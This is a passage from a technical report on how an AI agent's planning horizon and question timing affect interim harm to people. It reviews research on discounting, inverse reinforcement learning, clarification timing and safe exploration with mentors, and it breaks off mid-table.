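When designers lower γ for stability, the agent's ranking of questions is an artefact of that choice, skewed away from recurring preferences. Such an agent asks about the afternoon's noise and gives the letters too little attention. An agent has the opposite fault if its designers chose a very long horizon, or the long-run average, to simplify the theory.

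### What people's own discounting looks like

Copying a person's discount factor is hard because people do not seem to have a single one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people better than exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), while exponential discounting gives it γ^t. A hyperbolic discounter can reverse a decision merely because time has passed. In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Only exponential discounting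 always avoids such reversals. An agent that is meant to adopt this person's horizon has to choose between their preference when buying the membership and their preference one step later.

Language models appear to be much more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The estimated discount rate k, measured per day, was 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At these rates, a reward loses half its weight after about 625 days for the two models and 77 days for those people.

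In an original calculation, we applied these numbers to the one-off garden example, with a day as one step. At the person's k of 0.013, the garden answer is worth more if the heating will run for less than about 140 days. At the model's k of 0.0016, the limit is about 86 days. If the heating will run for four months, a model using its own patience would therefore ask about the heating, while the person would want it to ask about the garden. If the heating will run for years, both would put the heating first. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire is about money, and patience with money may not carry over to noise or trampled plants.

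A designer could instead tell the model what the user's time preference is. *EconEvals* (2025) includes such a test, in which models choose for a user between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years. In some versions, the prompt states an annual interest rate that the choices should follow, which tests whether the model can apply someone else's time preference instead of its own.

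### Inferring a horizon from behaviour

An agent could also try to infer a person's horizon from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but most of its methods assume that the discount factor is known. In the lasting version of the garden, suppose someone with γ = 0.9 minds the damage but crosses anyway, because the damage adds up to only 1 for them and the detour loses 2. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 counts the damage as 10 and wrongly concludes that the person does not mind it. If the agent is certain of this conclusion, asking about the garden has no value to it, so it never discovers the mistake.

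Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can, in the worst case, lead to a learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so a person with discount factor γ behaves exactly as before. With a slightly different discount factor, the additions no longer cancel, and if Φ is large enough, what remains outweighs the true reward.

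This is a worst case. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), remarks that a nearly correct discount factor will presumably give nearly correct policies. The garden observer made a larger error by assuming a horizon ten times too long. Errors of that size are plausible, since published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

Watching several people can help. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors, such as doctors who take patients off ventilators sooner or later. If the learner assumes a wrong discount factor, either no reward function explains the behaviour, or one does but may be false. In experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted everyone's behaviour,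 so the learner could usually identify both the horizons and the reward. In the garden, a neighbour with a longer horizon who takes the detour would reveal that people mind the damage. But this inference requires that both neighbours want the same things. If their preferences may also differ, the person who crosses may simply not care about plants.

Even when the true discount factor is known, a learner may do better with a lower one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the possible error into two parts. One comes from having too little data. A longer horizon makes more policies potentially optimal, so the learner can more easily find a reward function that fits the few observed actions and fails elsewhere. The other comes from planning with the wrong horizon, and its limit is proportional to

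1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ)

where γ₀ is the expert's discount factor and γ the learner's. The first part grows with γ and the second shrinks, so the best choice can lie below γ₀.

Xu and colleagues tested this with two algorithms on four grid-world tasks, where the expert's discount factor was 0.99. In every task and with every amount of data, the learner matched the expert's actions best when it used a lower discount factor than the expert's. It could find a suitable discount factor by learning from 80 percent of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

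The shorter horizon here guards against overfitting, but the expert still cares about the next 100 steps. An agent that took the learned discount factor as the person's real horizon and used it to rank questions would undervalue questions about lasting damage. The tests could not reveal this danger because every state in them can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. They also count wrong actions equally in all states, regardless of how often the expert visits each one.

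### Agents with several horizons

A somewhat longer planning horizon can lead an agent to do more harm. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes a fork where the left-hand branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right-hand branch brings a gain of 50 and then a loss of 50. The agent goes right when its discount factor, γ, is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore moves it from the left-hand branch to the one with the loss.

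The planning horizon also affects how much the answer to a question is worth to the agent at the fork. In a variation devised for this report, the final loss of 50 has only an even chance of happening, and the agent can ask whether it will. At γ = 0.5, the agent goes right whatever the answer, so the answer is worth nothing. At γ = 0.9, it would go left if it knew the loss was coming, and the answer is worth 2.75.

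The paper's learner estimates value separately for ten discount factors, with horizons from two steps to no limit, and a small network sets the weight each gets in each state. The best single horizon varied across its three tasks, from 16–32 steps for gathering scattered rewards to 128 steps for a world with a large prize that disappears after a time. When the tasks followed one another, the learner collected 36 to 40 of the 40 available points, although in about half of the runs the network gave most weight in the third task to discount factors that did worse when used alone.

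This method spares designers from choosing γ by hand, but it does not measure people's patience. The network adjusts the weights to predict the undiscounted total reward, so the reward function still determines what counts as a good horizon. If that function omits the nurse's lost sleep, no weighting of the ten horizons will account for it.

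## Questions that must be asked before the damage is done

Even an agent whose discount factor matches people's own can neglect interim harm by asking its questions in the wrong order. If the robot asks the nurse next door about drilling only after it has drilled all afternoon, her answer comes too late to spare her the noise. The question about room temperature is still useful later, because the owner loses only one day's benefit for each day the robot delays.

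### One question per step

Suppose the agent in the garden example can ask one question at every step, instead of only one overall, and gets each answer before it acts. This version is original, like the earlier ones. The agent crosses the garden at step 0, so it must ask about the garden at step 0 to use the answer. The heating starts at step 1, so the agent can still ask about it at step 1.

At γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses questions greedily compares 0.99 for the heating answer with 0.80 for the garden answer and asks about the heating first. It earns 0.99 and crosses the garden without knowing whether anyone minds. It can ask again at step 1, but no useful question remains. If it instead asked about the garden at step 0 and the heating at step 1, it would earn 0.80 + 0.99 = 1.79.

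| γ | First question under greedy selection | Earned with heating first | Earned with garden first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | garden | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | heating | 0.99 | 1.79 |
| 0.999 | heating | 9.99 | 10.79 |

Asking about the garden first is better by 0.8 at every γ, so this order is right for agents with finite horizons as well as for the bias-optimal agent.

The agent makes this mistake because it does not plan the order of its questions. A long horizon alone does not explain it, since the horizon is the same whichever question comes first. Greedy selection values each question as if the agent had to ask it now or never, as in the one-question case, where Cohn and colleagues proved greedy selection optimal. The agent does have to ask the garden question now, but it can ask the heating question one step later at almost no loss.

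The loss from waiting is easy to work out. If an answer is worth v at every step from now on, putting the question off for k steps loses

v(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

which is never more than kv. A longer horizon therefore makes the heating answer more valuable without making it much more urgent. At γ = 0.999, the agent would have to put off the heating question for about 83 steps to lose as much as it loses by missing the garden question once.

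The same reasoning applies to longer lists. Suppose there are ten settings, as in the earlier example, with answers worth 0.010 down to 0.001 per step, and the garden is five steps ahead. At γ = 0.999, greedy selection ranks every setting above the garden, so the agent reaches the garden after five or six questions about heating and crosses it without having asked about it. An agent that plans ahead asks about the five most valuable settings, then the garden, then the other five settings. Delaying those last five answers by one step each loses at most 0.015, and asking about the garden in time gains 0.8.

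Wang and colleagues discuss a related case, in which only the person can supply the missing answers and the agents have no other work. They note that the person should then first answer the question whose delay loses the most per period, which is Smith's rule from scheduling theory (1956). In the garden example, this means comparing 0.8 with 0.01, which puts the garden first at every horizon. However, Wang and colleagues assume that an agent cannot finish its task without the missing answer, so in their model a late answer delays the work but never arrives after the damage.

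Looking only one step ahead can also fail when several questions are due at the same time. If the agent must make two garden-like decisions at step 5, it has to ask about one of them by step 4, even though either question could still wait at that point. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person. When the agents have plenty of other work, this estimate can be zero for every pair, because the person could answer any two questions before either agent needs the reply. But the person may still be unable to answer all of them in time. In some cases, a version of the method that postpones questions when the estimates are tied incurs nearly 1.62 times the lowest possible cost, while a version that has the person answer a question whenever there is a tie is optimal.

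### How late an agent can ask

Asking every question at the start would ensure that none is asked too late, but some would be wasted. An agent that never reaches the garden doesn't need an answer about it, and by waiting, the agent may find out which answers it needs.

Cohn and colleagues tested a rule for this, called Ask When Impacts Next Action. The agent finds the question with the highest greedy value and checks whether any possible answer would change its next action. If not, it acts and checks again in its new state. For a single question about where actions lead, the rule raised the average gain in their nine-square grid from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could wait to ask until it knew which bad square it had strayed near. Asking at a random time gave 0.750. The rule made no difference for questions about rewards, since the agent could already use those answers to choose its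 route before setting off.

In the garden example, the published rule doesn't help. At γ = 0.99, the highest-ranked question is about the heating, but no answer to it would change what the agent does at step 0. The agent therefore postpones it and crosses the garden without checking the second question on its list. A small change fixes this. If the agent first discards every question that could not affect its next action and then ranks the rest, it asks about the garden at step 0 and the heating at step 1, whatever its horizon.

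*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) points out a weakness in the original rule that the repaired rule shares. One very unlikely answer that would change the next action is enough to make the agent ask, so it may ask many questions of almost no value. Cohn suggests requiring a minimum value, perhaps through a penalty per question, and leaves the full problem of when to ask to later work. As before, a fixed penalty of 0.5 would keep the garden question, while a minimum set as a share of the plan's total value could rule it out at long horizons.

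*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes a different trigger, under which an agent should start on plans with a large impact, then pause to learn more about the reward when an action would destroy option value (the ability to pursue other goals later). Like the side-effect penalties, this trigger would protect the box of letters but not the nurse's sleep.

Some agents rely on corrections instead of questions. In one test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, simulated users could accept an assistant's answer to an ambiguous query or correct it. The assistant often calculated that asking first would be no better than answering at once and being corrected. This is sensible when a mistake is easy to fix. If the heating is on the wrong setting for a day, the owner can change it and has lost only one day at the right setting. But a correction comes after the agent acts, so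 if the agent has already crossed the garden, the correction can only help with the next one.

### Acting while the answer is on its way

People do not always answer at once, so the agent may have to ask earlier. If an answer takes two steps to arrive, the agent must ask about the garden at least two steps before crossing it. If it waits until the answer could change its next action, it will ask too late.

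The agent must also decide what to do in the meantime. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), treat this as a single choice with two parts: a question q and a transient policy π, which is the agent's conduct until the answer arrives. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a pair is

Q(s, q, π) = −c(q) + E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^τ V*(s_τ, b′)]

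The first term is the penalty for asking the question. The second is the reward the agent expects to collect while waiting, where τ is the number of steps until the answer arrives and R̄ is again the average reward function. The third is the value of the best plan from s_τ, the agent's state when the answer arrives, given its updated beliefs b′ and assuming it asks no further questions.

The third term accounts for expiry. If the agent has already crossed the garden by step τ, its best plan from there is the same whatever the answer is, so the answer has no value. If the agent is still at the gate, the answer loses value only through discounting.

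To find the best pair of question and behavior while waiting for the answer, the algorithm considers each question in turn. It calculates the value of receiving the answer in each state the agent could be in when the answer arrives, then uses those values as final rewards in a short planning problem that covers only the wait. Solving that problem gives the best way to act while waiting. After doing this for every question, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total value.

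In a simulated assembly task, an agent built a machine from three components, each of which could be one of three types, without knowing which types the user preferred. Each component took two steps, one to select it and one to assign its type, and the agent could not undo an assignment. Every step before the machine was complete incurred a penalty of 0.2. The agent could ask once, at the start, what the user would choose for one component, and the answer came two steps later. Asking carried no extra penalty. The discount factor was 0.9, and the results are averages over 180 trials with different starting beliefs.

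| Method | Conduct while waiting | Rank by average value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | chosen together with the question | 1 |
| Question fitted to the old plan | carries on as if it had not asked | 2 |
| No question | none needed | 3 |
| Question fitted to waiting | does nothing until the answer arrives | 4 |

The agent that always waited for an answer did worse than one that never asked, because idling for two steps lost more than the best answer gained. The second method assigned components in a fixed order, so it sometimes had to skip a more useful question because the answer would have come after the assignment. The joint planner asked about a component it was unsure of and assigned the ones it was surer of while it waited for the answer.

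This was a small test at a single short horizon. Assigning a component resembles crossing the garden because an answer about the component is useless once the agent has assigned it. But a bad assignment stays in the finished machine and lowers its final score. The only penalty before then is for delay, so the results show how to get an answer while it is still useful but do not measure harm to anyone during the work.

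The method removes an earlier obstacle in the garden example, where an agent with a two-step wait and nothing else to do did slightly better by crossing without asking. Suppose the agent also has two steps of other work, which it can do before or after the crossing but must finish before the heating starts. It can ask, do that work while it waits, and then cross or take the detour depending on the answer. By this report's calculation, asking then gains 0.8γ², or 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.80 at γ = 0.999, because the agent loses no time by waiting.

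The order of questions matters even more when answers are slow. The 2012 model allows only one unanswered question at a time. If the agent asks about the heating at step 0, it cannot ask about the garden until step 2, and that answer comes at step 4, so an agent due to cross at step 3 must postpone the crossing or cross without the answer. If it asks about the garden first, the heating answer comes two steps later than it could have, which loses at most 0.02.

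An agent can also keep looking for the answer after it has asked. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent may withdraw its question if it finds the missing fact in old records first. In one example, where the records have an even chance of containing the fact, this option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. But the person answers more often, because the agent now asks immediately instead of searching first. Designers who judge an agent only by how rarely it interrupts people would therefore rate it worse with this option.

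Current language-model systems similarly separate work that can go ahead from work that must wait. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reasons and acts while the user is still giving it information. A task manager starts tool calls early if they are safe to run speculatively, holds unsafe ones until a final signal to commit, and can correct or remove queued calls when new information makes them wrong. Whether this prevents interim harm depends largely on which calls the system classes as unsafe, because a rule that holds back only irreversible actions would let the drilling start.

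### Late clarifications in tests of language models

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly missing information loses its use. In this study, published in May 2026, they begin with a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here VOI(t) is the value of receiving the information at time t, and C(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions up to then that depend on it. The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. If the agent's first action is to cross the garden, C jumps from 0 to 1 and the answer about the garden becomes worthless. The bound does not suit the heating example. After a month, nearly all of the agent's actions have depended on the setting, so C is close to 1, but the answer would still improve every later day. The bound therefore suits tasks that end, with no long steady state afterward.

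Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks with missing information in their experiment, all from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *LHAW* removed four kinds of detail from complete instructions: the goal (what to deliver), constraints (rules and thresholds), inputs (where to find the data) and context. The tasks covered short jobs with online tools (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

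The agents could not ask questions. Instead, a message supplied the missing detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual number of actions. In two further conditions, the agent had the detail from the start or never received it. Four models took part, one of them only in the online-tool tasks, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

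| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, online tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, software repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
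| Input, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Information about the goal lost its value fastest, but only in the online-tool tasks. There, success fell from 0.78 as the information came later, and by 70 percent of the way through the run, agents did no better than if they had never been told. This result comes from 18 combinations of task and model. In software repair, delaying information about constraints reduced success more slowly, from 0.81 to 0.68, and the information still helped at 90 percent. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking, but the software-repair results contradict this for goals, constraints and inputs.

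These results differ from what a simple reading of the garden example would suggest, which is that rules about how to reach the final result should stop being useful first and information about the result itself should stay useful. In a run of 6 to 20 actions, most actions depend on the goal and the run ends when the product is finished, so a late answer about the file format has no later steps to improve. If the agent produced the same report every week, that answer would still help with every later report, as the heating answer does.

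The score also measures task success, not harm. An agent that breaks a rule halfway through can still succeed if it repairs the result before the end, for example by rescaling the figures in a budget report once it learns which units to use. But it could not give the nurse back her sleep, so the slow decline for constraints does not mean that questions about interim harm can wait.

Gulati and colleagues come closest to measuring what happens along the way when they count wasted work, meaning actions before the message that did not occur when the agent had full instructions. In the office tasks, the share of these actions rose from zero when the message came at 10 percent of the run to 21.7 percent when it came at 90 percent. In software repair, their average number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.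 They also don't measure harm, since a harmless file search counts the same as a disruptive one.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which three models could ask questions. They warned the model in the prompt that critical details might be missing and told it to use a tool for asking questions.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
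|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked | not given |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late, and that the best time to ask is within the first tenth of the run. They base that timing mainly on the online-tool tasks. In the office tasks themselves, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, and even fully informed agents succeeded at no more than 29 percent of them. Still, in the sessions, the models often worked through more than a third of a task before asking their first question, if they asked at all. By then, an agent could already have done any interim harm that occurs in the early steps.

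More deliberation does not necessarily lead an agent to ask questions sooner. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, on simulated purchasing tasks in which the agent was not given the latest acceptable delivery date. It chose the right supplier all 640 times and always recognised whether a set of documents contained the missing date. When the person was seldom available and searching was expensive, coordinating the questions of four such agents lowered the total cost by an average of 11 percent compared with a policy that ignored how the agents delayed one another. But a separate program decided when each agent should ask, so the test does not show how early the model would have asked on its own.

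## Safe exploration and what learning guarantees let pass

In the examples so far, the agent knew where the garden was and that somebody might mind if it crossed. An agent that learns by trial and error may cross before it knows there is anything to ask about. Researchers judge such agents mainly by regret, and most regret guarantees allow a lot of harm early on.

### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent misses because it has to learn about its surroundings. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares the learner with an agent that knows everything in advance and acts for the same number of steps, T:

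Regret(T) = T × g* − E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here g* is the best possible gain. The goal of most theorems is sublinear regret, which means that Regret(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, though total regret may still grow without limit. For a choice among k slot machines, for instance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a lower bound of order √(kT) on worst-case regret.

If regret grows like √T, it reaches 1,000 units after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the agent loses those units, and it may lose nearly all of them at the start, when it knows least. In the garden example, crossing when people mind loses 8 units more than the detour, so 1,000 units are enough for 125 harmful crossings. Over a hundred million steps, regret rises to 10,000 units, enough for 1,250 harmful crossings, while the average falls to 0.0001 per step.

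### Heaven or Hell

Some mistakes make even sublinear regret impossible. Suppose an agent starts with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns 1 per step forever, and the other to Hell, where it earns nothing forever, but the agent can't know in advance which is which. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version of this problem. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that if both actions are equally likely to be right, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 over T steps, because half the time the agent earns nothing.

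Theorists usually get around the problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, or that it starts afresh after each episode. Others keep the traps but score the agent only from where it now stands. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use

Regret(T) = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t)]

where V*(s_t) is the best value the agent could still get from its present state and V^π(s_t) is the value it will get. In Hell both are zero, so the regret stops growing. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get stuck in bad states early and that their guarantee therefore doesn't ensure a good policy.

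An original calculation shows what this definition forgives. It covers a million steps, with γ = 0.99 for the version that starts from the present state:

| Mistake at step 0 | Regret against the best run from the start | Regret from the present state |
|---|---|---|
| Entering Hell | 999,999 | 99 |
| Trampling plants that never recover | 99,998 | 8 |
| Crossing the garden, one-off harm | 8 | 8 |

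Scoring from the present state leaves out nearly all of the lasting damage. The one-off harm counts for its full 8 units under both definitions, but that is small compared with the thousand units the guarantee allows.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, gave the first regret bound for the classical form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. With their better exploration scheme, regret over T steps grows roughly like T^0.9, or about 250,000 units over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

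Asymptotic optimality permits even more harm. It requires only that the gap V* − V^π, measured from the agent's history so far, converge to zero. Harm that stops after a finite time doesn't affect whether an agent meets this standard, just as it doesn't affect the long-run average. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an agent can even meet a weaker version of the standard by steering into traps, where the best policy is simple.

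Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about agents that have the strong guarantee in every computable environment. Unless near-perfect reward forever is available, such an agent must keep exploring, so that every possible event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. They apply this to the agent's own destruction, but it holds for any event, including drilling next to a sleeping nurse. Their alternative, an agent named Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

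### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A mentor solves the Heaven or Hell problem by telling the agent which action to take. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely an agent can ask for help and still avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, from a weapons accident to a serious medical error.

At each step the agent sees an input x, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action y is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never sees the payoffs. Multiplying them over the whole run gives the chance of getting through without a catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

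Regret = Π μ(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ(x_t, agent's action)

The total of this regret must shrink to zero as T grows. A small average per step is not enough, since an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are worlds in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's probability of catastrophe approaches 1. Their construction divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent must guess wherever it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk, and the risks accumulate. With 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and a million steps, the agent would survive about once in 77,000 runs.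 That figure is this report's own calculation, using the steepest payoffs the construction allows.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action for input x′ is used at a similar input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action at x by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This holds if the class has a finite VC dimension, which measures how many arbitrary patterns it can reproduce, and the inputs are not too concentrated. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, an adversary can choose the inputs.

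The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random now and then, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.

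The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the threshold keeps each mistake from adding more than Lε to the risk.

### Earning reward where some moves are final

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require the agent to earn reward, in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They measure regret by comparing separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is correctly T − 1.

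The same algorithm works here. The proof splits regret into action-based and state-based parts. Action-based regret is what the agent loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the situations the agent gets into. State-based regret is what it loses by getting into worse situations. A wrong move might ruin all the remaining steps, so the proof limits state-based regret by multiplying the small bound on catastrophe by T.

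For inputs described by n numbers, the 2025 paper gives these bounds, apart from constants and logarithms:

| | Avoiding catastrophe | Earning reward |
|---|---|---|
| The score | product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe | sum of rewards |
| Regret must | shrink to zero in total | grow more slowly than T |
| Bound on regret | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Bound on questions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

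The bound for the product also assumes that no action is certain to cause catastrophe. With n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks about 32,000 questions, and its regret is about 0.03 for catastrophe and 32,000 for reward. With n = 10, it asks about 530,000 questions, more than one every two steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and part of it takes a great deal of computation.

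### A question prompted by unfamiliarity

This agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about, without estimating how valuable the answer would be. The first garden is unfamiliar, so the agent asks before crossing it, even if the heating will run for a thousand years. It also asks about the heating on the first day, and stops once the days look alike. If it had a limited number of questions, it would use them in the order that unfamiliar situations came up, so it would ask about a garden at step 0 before the heating.

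A longer run makes the agent more willing to ask about any given situation. The threshold for asking is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), so with n = 1 it falls from 0.01 for 10,000 steps to 0.001 for a million. When the budget is limited, however, the value of information makes a long-horizon agent less willing to ask.

The theorems also give more protection from interim harm than their focus on catastrophe suggests. The catastrophe bounds hold simultaneously for every payoff function that generalizes locally, and they cover sums of payoffs as well as products. A designer could therefore have the payoff represent the absence of a recoverable harm, such as a lost night's sleep. The total extra harm from the agent's worse choices would then approach zero as the run gets longer.

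That protection is limited because it compares the agent with what the mentor would do in the same situation. Suppose an early wrong turn takes the agent down a street where every route crosses a garden. The mentor would have to cross there too, so the harm counts only as state-based regret, and the bound on that regret allows about 32,000 units over a million steps. The protection also requires the mentor to know about the harm. For example, an owner who has never met the nurse next door will tell the robot to drill, unaware that this would harm the nurse.

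The agent also needs a description of the world that captures the differences that matter. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, so 3 mm and 3.1 mm should not count as similar. Two neighbouring front doors pose the same problem if a night worker lives behind only one of them. If the agent's description doesn't distinguish the doors, the agent asks before drilling near the first, then drills beside the second without asking.

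Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. For each input, their agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining is always worth 0, while following the policy is worth at most 1 but may do unlimited harm. They prove that an agent that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret, and that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far from anything familiar.

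Their solution is to act only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and to stop where the evidence already shows harm. The region grows with the length of the run, because a longer run makes a larger single loss tolerable, so here a long horizon makes the agent take more risks. For example, a robot choosing which afternoons to drill would try more doubtful ones if it had more afternoons ahead of it, and the regret it accepts would include a nurse losing sleep on one of them.

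### Always being able to return

An agent can also avoid irreversible mistakes without a mentor by never going anywhere it might not get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalise this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 − γ chance that someone recalls the agent. The agent may explore only by policies that would then let it return to its home state with probability at least δ. Checking this exactly is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute.

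They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. An explorer without the constraint soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units. With δ = 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. The constraint increased learning here because a stuck rover can't gather new information.

The constraint doesn't limit what an agent does between departure and return. A robot that drills all afternoon can still go back to its charging station, so it meets the constraint even at δ = 1. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework also accepts other limits, such as a minimum expected reward, but the experiments test only the ability to return. The side-effect penalties that discourage losing options have much the same gap.

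*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a check on each state itself. The agent includes a state in its safe area only if the state is immediately safe and the agent can return from it even after one random slip. How well this protects the nurse depends on what "immediately safe" means.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the need for a permanent effect. A safety measure g must stay at or above a threshold h at every step, with high probability. The agent may enter a new state s only if a known state s′ nearby satisfies

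lowest plausible g(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

If the lowest plausible value of g at the known state is 8, the threshold is 5 and L = 2 per metre, the agent can move up to 1.5 metres from that state. If g measured how quiet the nurse's bedroom is, a single loud afternoon would break the rule, but a limit on average harm would allow it. The condition does not depend on the planning horizon.

Someone must first decide that the bedroom is worth measuring, though, and an agent unsure of people's wishes would have to ask whether it is. Most research on safe exploration deals instead with uncertainty about how the world behaves. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), for example, the designers supply the constraints, and the agent obeys them under several plausible models of its world's dynamics. The method worked on real robots.

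### Pessimistic agents with mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent meant to avoid dangers that nobody has specified. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across those models is best.

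To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

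The horizon matters here because Cohen and Hutter multiply these values by 1 − γ. One margin they suggest is uniform between 0 and 2. An original calculation then gives the chance of deferring at the step where the difference arises, if the two values differ in no other way:

| γ | Mentor's plan better by 1, once | Mentor's plan better by 0.5 at every step |
|---|---|---|
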